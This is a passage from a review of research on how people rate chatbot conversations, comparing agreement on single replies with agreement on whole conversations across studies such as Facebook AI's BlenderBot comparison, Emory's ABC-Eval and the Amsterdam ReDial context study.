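The comparison also doesn't directly test whole-conversation ratings. A rater who gives one score at the end has no rules about how far a score may move, and can ignore poor replies in the middle or decide only then what the conversation was about.

Bodigutla and colleagues did collect ratings of whole conversations in a separate part of the study, where ten users rated a total of 1,042 sessions. Only the user rated each session, so agreement between raters can't be measured. The researchers instead trained models to predict these ratings. Adding the average of the predicted reply scores raised their best model's accuracy at telling satisfied users from dissatisfied ones from 68% to 79%. Reply quality evidently helps predict how a user will rate the whole conversation, although the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was still only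 0.60.

A user's final rating can depend on what they wanted from the conversation. In a follow-up paper, *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) describe a user who tries to book a table at two restaurants. The assistant doesn't support booking at the first and finds nothing available at the second, and it doesn't suggest another time or place. The user rated the conversation 4, while the model predicted 2.3. The paper attributes the difference to a generous user. But the user might have only wanted to find out whether a table was free, in which case the assistant did most of what they wanted.

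Outside raters have the same problem. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) compared one expert's ratings of 100 whole conversations with ratings from the people who had held them. The conversations came from the Alexa Prize, a competition for chatbots that make small talk. The kappa between the two sets of ratings was 0.13 on the full five-point scale, and 0.22 when scores were grouped as low (1 or 2) or high (3 to 5).

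The expert was stricter, giving low scores to 56% of the conversations, compared with the users' 40%. Even so, the two could have matched on up to 84% of conversations. The kappa of 0.22 implies that they matched on only about 60%, so they often disagreed about which conversations were bad. With only one expert, some of this may be personal taste. But it fits the idea that outsiders can follow a caller who wants a bus time more easily than someone who just wants a pleasant chat.

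### Dividing the conversation first

One way to deal with mixed goals is to separate them before judging anything. Piskala, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Goal*, do this for AIDA, a chatbot that helps employees with matters such as expenses and sick leave. They first label each turn as starting a new goal or continuing the last one, then judge each turn a success or a failure. A goal succeeds only if all its turns do, so it fails if the user has to rephrase a question before getting the right answer.

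This applies the worst-turn rule to each goal separately, so a failed request about expenses no longer counts against a good answer about sick leave. About 78% of AIDA's goals succeeded overall, compared with 66% of those that took more than one turn.

Dividing the conversation doesn't make the boundaries clearer, though. In the Leeds session, rater A would record one goal and one failure, a success rate of 0%. Rater B would record a failed goal and a successful one, or 50%. But a developer can now see that the raters divided the session differently, which they couldn't have learned from two final scores of 3 and 5. The method also treats each goal as a set of consecutive turns, so it can't handle a user who goes back to buying the ticket after ordering the taxi.

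*Mind the Goal* doesn't show whether people agree more when they work this way, because its figures compare people with AI models. The study uses three language models to label each conversation and takes the majority label, with human experts deciding when all three disagree. Experts who checked the models' labels agreed with them in about 75% of cases. The experts disagreed with the models about the goals or the quality of the turns in 13% of conversations, and about the cause of a failure in 17%.

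Some of that agreement may be automatic. The first turn always starts a new goal, so a one-turn conversation can be divided in only one way, and about 61% of AIDA's conversations had just one turn. Piskala and colleagues favoured longer conversations when choosing what to label, which would reduce this effect. A direct test would have two people independently divide the same multi-turn conversations, as the Alexa annotators did.

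### Recent evidence on reading intent

*From Words to Wisdom* (2025) suggests that people often disagree about what someone in a conversation is trying to do, but that the disagreement can be systematic. Two annotators labelled utterances in student conversations by purpose, such as building knowledge or getting the assignment done. They split between these two labels on 726 utterances, and in 93% of those cases the same annotator chose knowledge-building.

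This lopsided pattern suggests that the two annotators drew the line in different places, rather than that the utterances were too unclear to label. A few worked examples of borderline cases might therefore remove much of the disagreement. The Alexa paper doesn't report whether its annotators' disagreements about goals were similarly one-sided. If one annotator split sessions more finely than the others, clearer instructions might have raised the agreement score of 0.16 considerably.

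Misunderstandings between speakers are also hard to identify. In *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (March 2025), three annotators looked for them in 60 conversations from chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, and their agreement was modest. The two annotators who agreed best matched each other much better than any tested model matched the human labels. Newer models may do better, but this result is a reason to check model labels of intent against more than one person.

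Rating replies one at a time reduces the problem of unclear intent but doesn't eliminate it, because even a single message can be ambiguous. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the paper of the same name by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, reports that people who classified chatbot conversations by topic reached a kappa of 0.46. It also describes a user who asked how an email should look more professional. The paper's automatic classifier labeled this a question, but the commentator thinks the user wanted the email rewritten. If the reply were a list of tips, a rater who read the message as a question might give it a 5, while one who read it as a request for a rewrite might give it a 2.

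Not every judgement that depends on the conversation produces disagreement. In *LoCar* (2026), a study of assistants in cars, annotators agreed substantially on whether the assistant had understood the context. They agreed less on how well it asked for clarification, reflected on its mistakes and retained information. *LoCar* attributes the lower agreement to the possibility that several responses are each partly acceptable. If so, raters can know what a driver wants and still disagree about whether the assistant should have asked another question first.

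## Facebook AI's comparison of five methods: which turns shape the final verdict

In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared five ways of rating chatbots at Facebook AI. They collected turn scores and a final rating from the same person, which researchers need to find out how people combine turns into a verdict. Scores for later turns were more closely tied to the final rating than scores for earlier ones. That doesn't explain why raters disagree, because they may all favour the later turns to the same degree.

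### Five methods and four chatbots

Crowdworkers each played a persona and chatted with a bot until each side had sent six messages, starting with a fixed "Hi!". Two of the methods used one bot at a time. The worker marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting, and at the end scored the bot from 1 to 5 on the same three qualities.

The other three methods compared two bots. In one, the worker saw a reply from each bot at every turn and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply. In another, the worker read two finished conversations, each between a person and a bot, and chose the better speaker. In the last, the worker did the same with conversations that each bot had held with itself.

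All four bots were versions of Facebook's BlenderBot. The main version had 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. One variant had no minimum reply length, one had only 90 million parameters, and one was trained on Reddit posts without later fine-tuning on conversations. All four are primitive by the standards of 2026, so the study is now useful mainly as evidence about the rating methods.

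### Later turns and the final rating

Smith and colleagues averaged each worker's answers to the three questions, which gave every reply a score between 0 and 1. They then ran a regression, which finds the coefficients that make

final rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₆x₆

fit the actual final ratings as closely as possible. Here x₁ is the score for the first reply and x₆ the score for the last. If b₄ were 0.5, then among conversations with the same scores on the other five replies, the final rating would be half a point higher when the worker approved of the fourth reply on all three questions than when they approved on none. The coefficients were generally larger for later replies.

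Smith and colleagues read this as a possible recency effect, in which the most recent information counts most. The opposite is the primacy effect, in which the earliest information counts most. Solomon Asch found in 1946 that people who heard a list of someone's traits formed a better impression when the good traits came first. Later experiments found that recency is stronger when people give their judgement immediately, as these crowdworkers did.

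Another possible explanation, besides memory, is that the first reply only answers "Hi!", so there is little to judge, and scores that are mostly noise get small coefficients. When workers chose between replies, they preferred the main BlenderBot to a much smaller version on only 26% of first turns, apparently because the main model was less likely to begin with a greeting. They preferred it on 56% of second turns.

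The bots' scores also differed more on later replies. Workers found 67% of the untuned bot's first replies engaging but only 46% of its sixth replies, while the main version stayed at around 70%. The study's main regression pools all four bots, so some of the apparent influence of later turns may come from differences between bots. A late reply's score can also reflect earlier turns, since a reply may be at fault only because it repeats an earlier one.

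### Early turns in search, late turns in film recommendations

Other studies don't agree on which turns count most. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021), which studied Amazon's spoken chatbots, also reports that later turns had more effect on conversation ratings, but doesn't give the coefficients. For *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022), crowdworkers rated 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. A successful suggestion in the final turn counted more towards the overall rating than one in an earlier turn. This may have little to do with memory, because the purpose of the conversation is to find a film to watch.

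Chu, Ai and colleagues found the opposite in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022). University students and staff brought their own questions to a person playing a search assistant. After each conversation, they rated every turn and then the whole conversation. The researchers weighted the turn scores in different ways to predict which of two conversations the same user had rated higher. The predictions were best when early turns had the most weight. This may be because people ask their main question first and use later turns for follow-ups.

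The weights made surprisingly little difference. Here is how often the simplest model predicted the user's preference correctly:

| Source of the turn scores | Equal weights | Weights by position |
|---|---|---|
| Outside raters | 64.6% | 67.1% |
| The user | 86.3% | 87.4% |

Changing the weights added one to three percentage points, while replacing outsiders' turn scores with the user's own added more than twenty. In these conversations, the turn scores themselves mattered much more than how they were combined. But the conversations averaged only about three replies, which left little room for weighting to matter, and the model gave every user the same weights.

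Chu and colleagues also found that turns with high scores deserved more weight than turns with low ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people judge a conversation by its worst turn. They suspect the reason is that outside raters' low scores were less reliable than their high ones.

Another candidate is psychology's peak–end rule, which predicts that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. *From Experience to Memory* (2019) describes a 1993 experiment in which people watched short film clips and used a slider to report how they felt from moment to moment. A weighted average of the most extreme feeling and the final one best predicted how they rated the clip afterwards.

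The peak–end rule seems to work less well for milder experiences. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which the average feeling, weighted by how long each part of the day lasted, best predicted how people rated whole days, and ends hardly mattered. Most chats with an assistant are closer to an ordinary day than to the ice water and endoscopies of the classic experiments.

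Building a single weighting into an automatic evaluator is therefore risky. *SKG-Eval* (2026) gives turn *i* a weight proportional to e^(γ(i−1)), with γ above zero, so each turn counts more than the one before by a constant factor (about 1.65 if γ were 0.5). It then adjusts the score for whether quality is rising or falling. The stated reason is that a plain average is biased against conversations that improve, but this is a bias only if the ending matters more, and for Chu and colleagues' users it apparently didn't.

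### Shared habits and individual differences

Even a strong recency effect doesn't make raters disagree if they all have it. Suppose rater A's weight on turn *t* is mₜ + aₜ and rater B's is mₜ + bₜ, where mₜ is the average weight across all raters. If both give the turn the same score sₜ, the gap between their verdicts is

Σ (aₜ − bₜ)sₜ

Averaging the weights removes the differences between raters. If raters all give late turns the same extra weight and agree on how good each turn was, a bad ending lowers their verdicts by the same amount, so they still agree on the whole conversation. The shared weighting can magnify a disagreement they already have about the last turn.

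The regression by Smith and colleagues estimates average weights and does not measure how individual raters differ. If half the raters favoured early turns and half favoured late ones, as in the constructed example, the pooled coefficients could be almost equal across turns even though the raters' verdicts differed widely.

Measuring individual differences would mean letting the weights vary by rater, which requires many conversations from each one. Smith and colleagues allowed each worker only one conversation with each bot, so each had at most four, which is too few to estimate six weights for one person. In the single-bot methods, only the worker who held a conversation rated it, so there was also no way to check whether people with different weights would disagree about the same conversation.

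*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that individual differences matter. It used ratings from 90 people who had asked an assistant for help with plans such as recipes, gifts and trips. An AI judge with a summary of the user's past ratings predicted that user's scores for individual replies with a correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.21 for the best judge without one. A simple method that borrowed a score from the user's own history reached 0.33, so much of the improvement may come from knowing how generous each user is. Wang and colleagues suggest that a few key turns may dominate the final experience, but they don't estimate which turns count most for which users.

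Siro and colleagues found that raters valued different things. Some cared mostly about whether a film suggestion was relevant, while others were satisfied if a reply was interesting. The five raters' overall ratings had a kappa of 0.41, and the researchers classified 8 of the 40 conversations as subjective because the raters disagreed so much about them. These differences concern the qualities of a reply, not its position in the conversation. Two raters with different priorities could still give turns different weights if, say, the relevant replies came early and the interesting ones late.

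Personality might explain some of the variation between people. *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues, 2022) found hints that extraversion affects users' ratings, but didn't have enough data to be sure.

A rater's general generosity makes it harder to detect how much each turn affects the verdict. *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* cites a study showing that the peak–end rule and a simple average can give the same results when people differ from one another and their feelings persist from one moment to the next. Similarly, a generous rater may give high scores to every turn and to the whole conversation, so almost any set of turn weights will seem to predict the verdict. Subtracting each rater's average score before fitting the weights would help.

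### Which methods told the chatbots apart

Smith and colleagues also compared how well the five methods distinguished the bots. They expected the main BlenderBot to be the best, so they treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a more sensitive method. These are its win rates when the question was which bot the worker preferred:

| Main BlenderBot against | Pairs of replies | Pairs of conversations with people | Pairs of self-chats | Single replies | Single final ratings |
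|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version without fine-tuning | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |
| Version with no minimum length | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller version | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |

The 93% is high partly because of how the researchers counted wins. For pairs of replies, they dropped the first turn and counted a conversation as a win if the main version won most of the other five. The main version won 82% of those turns. If the choices had been independent, it would have won about 96% of conversations, so we should expect a rise like the one from 82% to 93% just from taking a majority of five. The 82% is still well above the 70% for pairs of conversations.

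Smith and colleagues think this is because the untuned bot often gave replies that didn't fit the conversation. Someone in the middle of a chat, with a sensible alternative on the screen, would notice such replies more easily than someone reading two finished transcripts. The comparison therefore changes both what is rated and who rates it, because participants chose between replies and outside raters chose between conversations.

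Whole-conversation methods were slightly better at separating the larger bot from the smaller one. The advantage was clearest when workers judged how human the bot seemed. On that question, single final ratings gave the larger bot a 66% win rate, compared with 52% when workers judged single replies. Small differences may become noticeable only over several turns. Choosing between replies can hide them because both bots always continue from the reply the worker preferred, which gives one bot's mistakes less chance to build up.

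These win rates don't measure agreement between raters. A method can detect that one bot is better on average even if two people would often disagree about a particular conversation. The study didn't report how much raters agreed about the same conversation for any of the five methods.

Smith and colleagues measured how much the win rates fluctuated over time by dividing the ratings into blocks representing 45 minutes of work and calculating the standard deviation of the win rate across blocks. The standard deviation was 14 to 16 percentage points for single final ratings, 12 to 14 for single replies and 8 to 11 for pairs of replies. They concluded that this larger fluctuation made single final ratings less attractive.

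The main reason for the difference is probably the number of ratings. Each conversation produced one final rating but six reply ratings, so each bot had an average of 58 to about 70 final ratings per question, compared with several hundred reply ratings. A 45-minute block would contain only about a dozen final ratings per bot, so chance alone could move the win rate by about 12 points. When the researchers reduced the reply ratings to one result per conversation, the resulting win rates fluctuated by 13 to 24 points for pairs of replies and 15 to 17 for single replies. The figures therefore don't show that people are less consistent when they judge a whole conversation.

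### Participants and outside raters

A person who took part in a conversation may judge it very differently from someone who reads it later. Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2022), in *What is wrong with you?*, studied conversations between Amazon's Alexa users and a chatbot built for small talk. Users could rate each conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. An experienced annotator then marked each of the bot's replies as appropriate or not and rated the whole conversation.

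The average of the annotator's reply scores correlated at 0.50 with outside ratings of the conversation but only 0.16 with the users' ratings. Some of this gap is expected because the same annotator gave both the reply scores and the outside rating, so a halo effect could link the two. A fairer comparison would use one outsider's reply scores to predict a different outsider's conversation rating.

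The users' own words were a better guide to their ratings. An automatic measure of how positive or negative users sounded correlated at 0.38 with the users' ratings and 0.48 with the annotators'. The measure used recordings as well as text, while the annotators only read transcripts and may have missed an irritated tone. Ghazarian and colleagues also point out that annotators could reread the conversation, while users of a spoken chatbot may have forgotten how it began.

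The search study by Chu and colleagues allows a more direct comparison of turns and whole conversations, because the same outside raters judged both on the same scale. Groups of three read each conversation, scored its turns in order and then scored the whole. On the full five-point scale, Fleiss' kappa was about −0.13 for both, even though more than 85% of the ratings either matched exactly or had just one rater out by a single point. The raters had particular trouble distinguishing "satisfied" from "highly satisfied". With those two grades merged, they agreed a little more about turns:

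| Kappa among outside raters | Whole conversations | Single turns |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| After rereading disputed cases | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| After seeing one another's first ratings | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The gap disappeared after raters reread the cases they disagreed about, before they saw anyone else's scores. This suggests that hasty judgements caused some of the extra disagreement about whole conversations. But part of the change may have come from raters choosing safer scores because they knew their ratings were in dispute.

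Discussion then raised the raters' agreement on whole conversations to a nearly perfect kappa of 0.96 on the full scale, but it didn't bring them closer to the users' preferences. Their combined scores matched users' preferences between pairs of conversations 71% of the time, both before any revision and after the discussion.

Outsiders also matched users' ratings slightly more often on turns than on whole conversations. With the top two grades merged, their first ratings agreed with the users' on 68% of turns and 62% of conversations. Chu and colleagues examined 33 conversations where the two sides differed by at least two points. The user gave the lower rating in 29 of them, most often because replies were too short. In two cases, the user complained that the assistant took too long to answer, which is easy to overlook in a transcript.

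AI judges have similar trouble. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) had four models rate 1,636 long conversations between strangers and compared their ratings with the participants' own reports of how well the conversation had gone. The best rank correlation was 0.32. The judges could usually tell a very successful conversation from a very unsuccessful one, but on more typical pairs none reached 70% accuracy, and always choosing the longer transcript achieved 61%. These were fairly small open models, so stronger ones might do better.

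When asked to compare two conversations directly, two of the four models chose the first one about 90% of the time. People who use AI judges therefore need to check whether the order of the conversations affects the verdict, as well as the order of turns within each conversation.

Participants' ratings aren't a perfect standard either. In a pilot for *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, annotators tried to predict the ratings that participants had given their own conversations. One annotator was also the participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks after first rating it, this person matched 80.5% of their own yes-or-no answers, compared with an average of 73.4% for other people's conversations. They also failed to reproduce their rating of how well the replies had suited them. This is only one case, but if participants often change their minds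 this much, even an outsider who understood the user perfectly wouldn't match all of their ratings.

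## Emory's chatbot study and other cases where the gap is small or absent

Researchers at Emory University had annotators rate the same chatbot conversations in four different ways. They reported no clear sign that people agree more about single replies than about whole conversations. Asking whether a reply had one specific fault did seem to raise agreement. Results from other datasets are mixed, and in some, people agree more about whole conversations.

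### Four schemes for one set of conversations

In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) collected 400 conversations between 46 undergraduates and four chatbots. The conversations averaged 30.3 messages, which the paper counts as turns, so each contained about 15 replies from the chatbot. Paid annotators who hadn't taken part then rated the conversations under four schemes:

- For whole-conversation scores, they rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as consistency, relevance and overall quality.
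- For per-turn scores, they rated every reply on the same scale and the same eight qualities.
- For side-by-side comparisons, they read two conversations and chose the better one on each quality.
- For behaviour labels, they answered yes or no for every reply on 16 specific behaviours, such as ignoring the user or getting a fact wrong. The researchers call this scheme ABC-Eval.

Second annotators repeated the ratings for 100 of the conversations (108 according to later papers). Most behaviour labels had higher alphas than most labels in the other three schemes. Agreement was about the same for the 1-to-5 scores and the side-by-side comparisons, except that annotators agreed more about overall quality when they compared two conversations.

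The paper shows these alphas in a chart, but two later papers on the same data give figures for three of the schemes. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) lists the alphas for both kinds of whole-conversation judgement:

| Quality | Whole-conversation scores | Side-by-side comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.41 | 0.19 |
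| Consistency | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Relevance | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Overall quality | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Emotional understanding | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Engagingness | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Proactivity | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Grammar | 0.13 | 0.22 |

These alphas are rough estimates because they come from only 108 conversations and 54 pairs. The margin of error for the whole-conversation scores is nearly 0.2 either way, so the order of the qualities is unreliable.

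Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, report the share of "yes" labels and the share of "no" labels that the other annotator matched, for nine of the behaviour labels. Adding the two shares and subtracting 1 gives Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa. With 1,634 replies, pi is almost identical to alpha.

| Behaviour | "Yes" labels matched | "No" labels matched | Scott's pi |
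|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a fact wrong | 67.8% | 97.4% | 0.65 |
| Ignores the user | 61.6% | 95.5% | 0.57 |
| Repeats information | 58.7% | 96.4% | 0.55 |
| Shows empathy | 69.7% | 81.6% | 0.51 |
| Is irrelevant | 54.3% | 91.3% | 0.46 |
| Contradicts common sense | 55.6% | 88.6% | 0.44 |
| Contradicts the user | 48.8% | 94.8% | 0.44 |
| Lacks empathy | 51.5% | 92.0% | 0.44 |
| Contradicts itself | 44.3% | 96.3% | 0.41 |

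The lowest alpha for the behaviour labels is about level with the highest for whole-conversation scores. The average alpha is 0.50 for the behaviour labels, 0.30 for side-by-side comparisons and 0.28 for whole-conversation scores. This comparison somewhat favours the behaviour labels, because the researchers chose these nine from the original 16 partly for their reliability.

Even the better agreement figures include plenty of disagreement. The two annotators agreed on whether a reply contained a self-contradiction for 93% of replies, but when one found a self-contradiction, the other usually didn't.

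### A precise question or a smaller unit

The Emory paper covers the per-turn scores only in the chart and a general description, which mentions no gap between the two 1-to-5 schemes. Both schemes ask the same questions, one about single responses and the other about whole conversations. The behaviour labels also apply to single responses but ask different questions, and they did better than the per-turn scores. This suggests that asking a precise question matters more than rating a smaller unit.

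Suppose a chatbot says early on that it has no pets and later mentions its dog. An annotator scoring consistency from 1 to 5 has to decide how serious the contradiction is and which of the two replies to mark down. With the behaviour label, the annotator only checks whether a reply contradicts something the chatbot said earlier, so they label the later reply and don't have to judge how serious the contradiction is.

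However, the behaviour labels had other advantages. Annotators practised on three conversations for each labelling task, with feedback on their mistakes. To qualify for the real work, they could differ from the researchers' answers on at most one or two replies in the last practice conversation, depending on the task. Finch and colleagues describe no such training for the other schemes. In a small pilot, agreement was 0.43 among all annotators who took the training and 0.45 among those who passed, so the screening may not have mattered much, but the pilot didn't measure how much the practice itself helped.

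The number of questions per task also varied. Annotators scoring whole conversations rated all eight qualities together, while those scoring replies rated one quality at a time. Pilot results suggest that this may affect agreement. Agreement on the behaviour labels was 0.18 in an earlier pilot, when each task had four to nine labels, and 0.49 in the next, when each had one to four. The second pilot had more graduate-level annotators, but agreement among graduate-level annotators alone also rose, from 0.39 to 0.50. If long lists of questions lower agreement, the study's design put whole-conversation scores at a disadvantage, which makes the lack of a reported gap more notable.

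The study also lacks the most useful comparison, a precise question about a whole conversation, such as "Did the chatbot contradict itself at any point?" If annotators agreed on the answer as much as they agree about individual replies, developers could get most of the benefit of labeling every reply without doing so.

The two 1-to-5 schemes can be compared label by label on a different result, which is how well they told the four chatbots apart. On six of the eight qualities, per-turn scores showed a statistically significant difference in more of the six possible chatbot pairs than whole-conversation scores did. For overall quality, per-turn scores separated four pairs and whole-conversation scores separated one. The schemes tied on consistency, with two pairs each, and whole-conversation scores did better on emotional understanding, with three pairs against one.

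This doesn't mean that people agreed more about the replies. Per-turn scoring produces about 15 times as many scores, and replies from the same conversation tend to be similar. If the significance tests treated the replies as independent, they overstated the sensitivity of per-turn scoring.

### What the extra time buys

The schemes differ a lot in how long they take. These are the median times for one conversation, or for one pair in the case of side-by-side comparisons:

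| Scheme | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Whole-conversation scores, eight qualities | 2.8 |
| Side-by-side comparisons, eight qualities | 4.4 |
| Behaviour labels, final selection | 15.2 |
| Per-turn scores, eight qualities | 19.9 |
| Behaviour labels, all 16 | 25.6 |

A developer could collect seven sets of whole-conversation scores in the time one person takes to score every reply on all eight qualities. According to the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging seven people's scores would raise the reliability of the overall quality score from 0.29 to about 0.74 if the raters' errors are independent.

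Much of the difference in time, though, comes from the number of passes through the conversation. The per-turn figure covers eight separate tasks, one for each quality, which average about 2.5 minutes each. A developer who only wants to measure overall quality could therefore have someone score every reply in about the time the Emory annotators took to give all eight whole-conversation scores. A single whole-conversation score would presumably take even less time, but the annotator would have to read the same text.

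Finch and colleagues conclude that whole-conversation scores may be the most cost-effective and robust way to measure overall quality, and recommend adding behaviour labels to identify what a chatbot does wrong. Their results support this. When they used both to predict how the students had rated their own conversations, the whole-conversation scores largely duplicated one another, while most of the useful behaviour labels added new information. An annotator who gives eight scores in under three minutes may mostly be recording one general impression, which is a bigger problem for diagnosing faults than for measuring overall quality.

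The follow-up study on evaluator groups gives some support to the word "robust". Finch and colleagues also had three chatbot developers and eight outside students rate some of the conversations. Developers tended to see larger differences between the chatbots than the other groups did. The other groups, including the students who had held the conversations, gave similar estimates of these differences. Their estimates seldom differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations when raters scored whole conversations, but varied more when raters compared conversations side by side.

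Agreement about individual conversations depended heavily on who was rating. For overall quality, alpha was 0.29 among the paid annotators, 0.46 among the outside students and 0.61 among the developers. The last two figures are uncertain because they are based on 37 and 25 conversations, but the range is as wide as the average gap between whole-conversation scores and behaviour labels. The paid annotators agreed with the participants (0.23) nearly as well as they agreed with one another. By taking part, the participants apparently learned little about the quality of these conversations that the annotators couldn't see, perhaps because they were chatting without any particular goal.

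### Datasets with no gap, or a reversed one

The FED dataset contains human ratings of single replies and whole conversations. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) reports agreement of 0.5 to 0.8 for its 375 replies, depending on which quality was rated, and 0.7 to 0.8 for its 125 conversations. If anything, people agreed more about the conversations.

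One reason may be that both tasks involved about the same amount of reading. Each reply came with an average of 10.4 earlier messages, and the conversations averaged 12.7 messages. However, people rated replies for qualities such as relevance and understandability, and conversations for qualities such as coherence and diversity. Of the qualities that Zhang and colleagues use, only overall quality appears at both levels, and a range doesn't show where overall quality falls within it.

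The same paper shows that agreement about replies varies widely between datasets. It was above 0.7 in two of the other datasets but about 0.3 in ConTurE, even though ConTurE's replies came with an average of only 3.8 earlier messages. This makes it risky to compare agreement about replies in one dataset with agreement about conversations in another.

In *Interaction Matters* (Gao, Roever and Lau, 2024), annotators agreed almost equally on features of words (alpha = 0.63), features of utterances (0.64) and whole conversations (0.65). The study used half-hour conversations in English between pairs of Chinese speakers, with no chatbot involved. Annotators marked 17 linguistic features in the text and scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on how the speakers managed topics, how informal they were, and how they opened and closed the conversation.

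The first two figures are more alike than they sound. For both, the researchers compared the annotators' markings word by word, so two annotators who noticed the same expression but marked slightly different stretches of text would count as partly disagreeing. Scoring the conversations was also easier than their length suggests. A rater can judge the opening and closing from the first and last few lines, and the speakers' level of formality probably changed little in half an hour.

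Some evidence suggests that these qualities were stable. Gao and colleagues had annotators score 60 excerpts of up to 12 turns, and these scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the scores for the full conversations. Lasting differences between conversations make agreement about long items more likely, as in the constructed example. But the paper doesn't report the correlation for each label, and it is unclear how annotators judged the opening of a conversation from an excerpt taken from the middle.

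*ConvoDrift* has the highest agreement of any of these datasets, with an alpha of 0.964 for coherence across turns. Three annotators rated the same 175 conversations, which a language model had written. In each one, a simulated user asks for a short text, such as an email or a tweet, and then requests five revisions. Annotators also agreed closely on fluency (0.946) and on whether the replies followed the user's instructions (0.900). The conversations are quick to read, and because each one revises a single text, annotators have little room to disagree about what the user wants.

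The annotators also corrected labels showing which turns asked for a change of tone and in which direction the tone moved. Their alphas for these turn-level labels were 0.763 and 0.777, well below those for the whole conversations. This appears to reverse the usual gap within one dataset, but the paper gives the same two values for the whole-conversation scores on the accuracy of the tone labels, so it may have used one set of results for both. Either way, agreement was lowest on judgements that required annotators to check individual turns.

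At the other extreme, the annotators in *Useless but Safe?* had an alpha of only 0.069 when they judged whether single messages from simulated users sounded natural. Three of 38 online participants rated each message. The paper attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in how people used the four-point scale, since only 14.2% of disagreements involved both "completely natural" and "not at all natural". Annotators also differed widely in how often they accepted messages, which fits this explanation.

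The majority verdict that 82.1% of messages were natural is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. If each annotator had called a random 73% of messages natural without reading them, at least two of the three would have called a message natural about 82% of the time. All three would have rejected it about 2% of the time, close to the paper's figure of 2.6%. People evidently tended to find the messages natural, but they hardly agreed about which ones weren't. Annotators can disagree even about a single message when the question is as open as "Does this sound natural?"

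### Faults that no single reply has

Even when raters agree more about single replies than about whole conversations, they may be judging different properties. Some properties belong to the conversation, so raters need to see several replies to judge whether a chatbot repeats itself or stays consistent with what it said before.

Finch and colleagues dropped one chatbot, CEM, after a pilot in which students gave its conversations an average of 1.1 out of 5. The researchers had used its designers' published code to train it to give a single empathetic reply, which it did well. In a longer conversation, it kept offering encouragement. It told one student "I am sure you will be fine!" and, two replies later, answered a question about what it did for work with "I am sure you will do great!" Anyone reading that last exchange would notice that it had ignored the question, but only someone who had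 seen the earlier replies would see the constant reassurance as a fault.

Annotators who rate every reply with the earlier conversation in view can catch this kind of problem if they know to look for it. To apply the Emory labels for repetition and self-contradiction, they check each reply against what came before. The self-contradiction label separated five of the six pairs of chatbots and the repetition label separated three, while consistency scores of either kind separated two.

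Averaging general scores is more likely to hide faults such as contradictions. If 14 replies get a 5 and one contradictory reply gets a 1, the average is still 4.73. A user who has just learned that the chatbot made up its earlier story might rate the conversation much lower. A fault found in few replies can also affect many conversations. If 5% of replies contained a contradiction, and contradictions occurred independently, 54% of conversations with 15 replies would have at least one.

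Omissions are harder still, because there may be no reply to mark down. If a chatbot gives 15 good answers but never asks the user anything, an annotator could reasonably score every answer highly and still find the conversation one-sided.

*Useless but Safe?* uses an automated test that shows how far turn and conversation scores can diverge. The test has a checklist, averaging 18 items, of information that would help the user. A turn's score is the share of items covered in that reply, while the conversation's score is the share covered in at least one reply. Suppose one model covers the same 9 of 18 items in each of three replies, and another covers a different 6 each time. The first scores 50% on every turn and 50% overall, while the second scores 33% on every turn and 100% overall.

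## The Amsterdam film-recommendation study: how much of the conversation raters read

Seeing more of a conversation doesn't always help raters agree, although some faults show up only when raters can see earlier replies. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) at the University of Amsterdam had crowdworkers judge the same replies with different amounts of the earlier conversation. With more context, they agreed more about whether a reply was relevant, but their agreement about whether it was useful rose slightly and then fell. The conversations were short, so the results are mostly about what raters need to know rather than how much they can read.

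### Relevance and usefulness

The conversations came from ReDial, a collection of more than 11,000 chats in which one person recommends films to another. Siro and colleagues treated the person recommending films as the system and chose replies from 40 conversations. They showed each reply with zero, three or seven earlier messages, and counted seven as the full history. Three crowdworkers answered each question about each reply in each condition.

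Raters judged relevance by saying whether the recommended film fitted the user's request. They rated usefulness on a three-point scale and also saw the user's next message, because a film can fit the request but still not suit the user, for example if they dislike the lead actor.

| Earlier messages shown | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three | 0.61 | 0.68 |
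| Seven | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The researchers think context helps with relevance because ReDial users usually say what they want early on. A rater who sees only "Anything else like that?" has to guess what "that" was. Raters without the earlier conversation tended to give replies the benefit of the doubt and called more of them relevant than raters who could see it.

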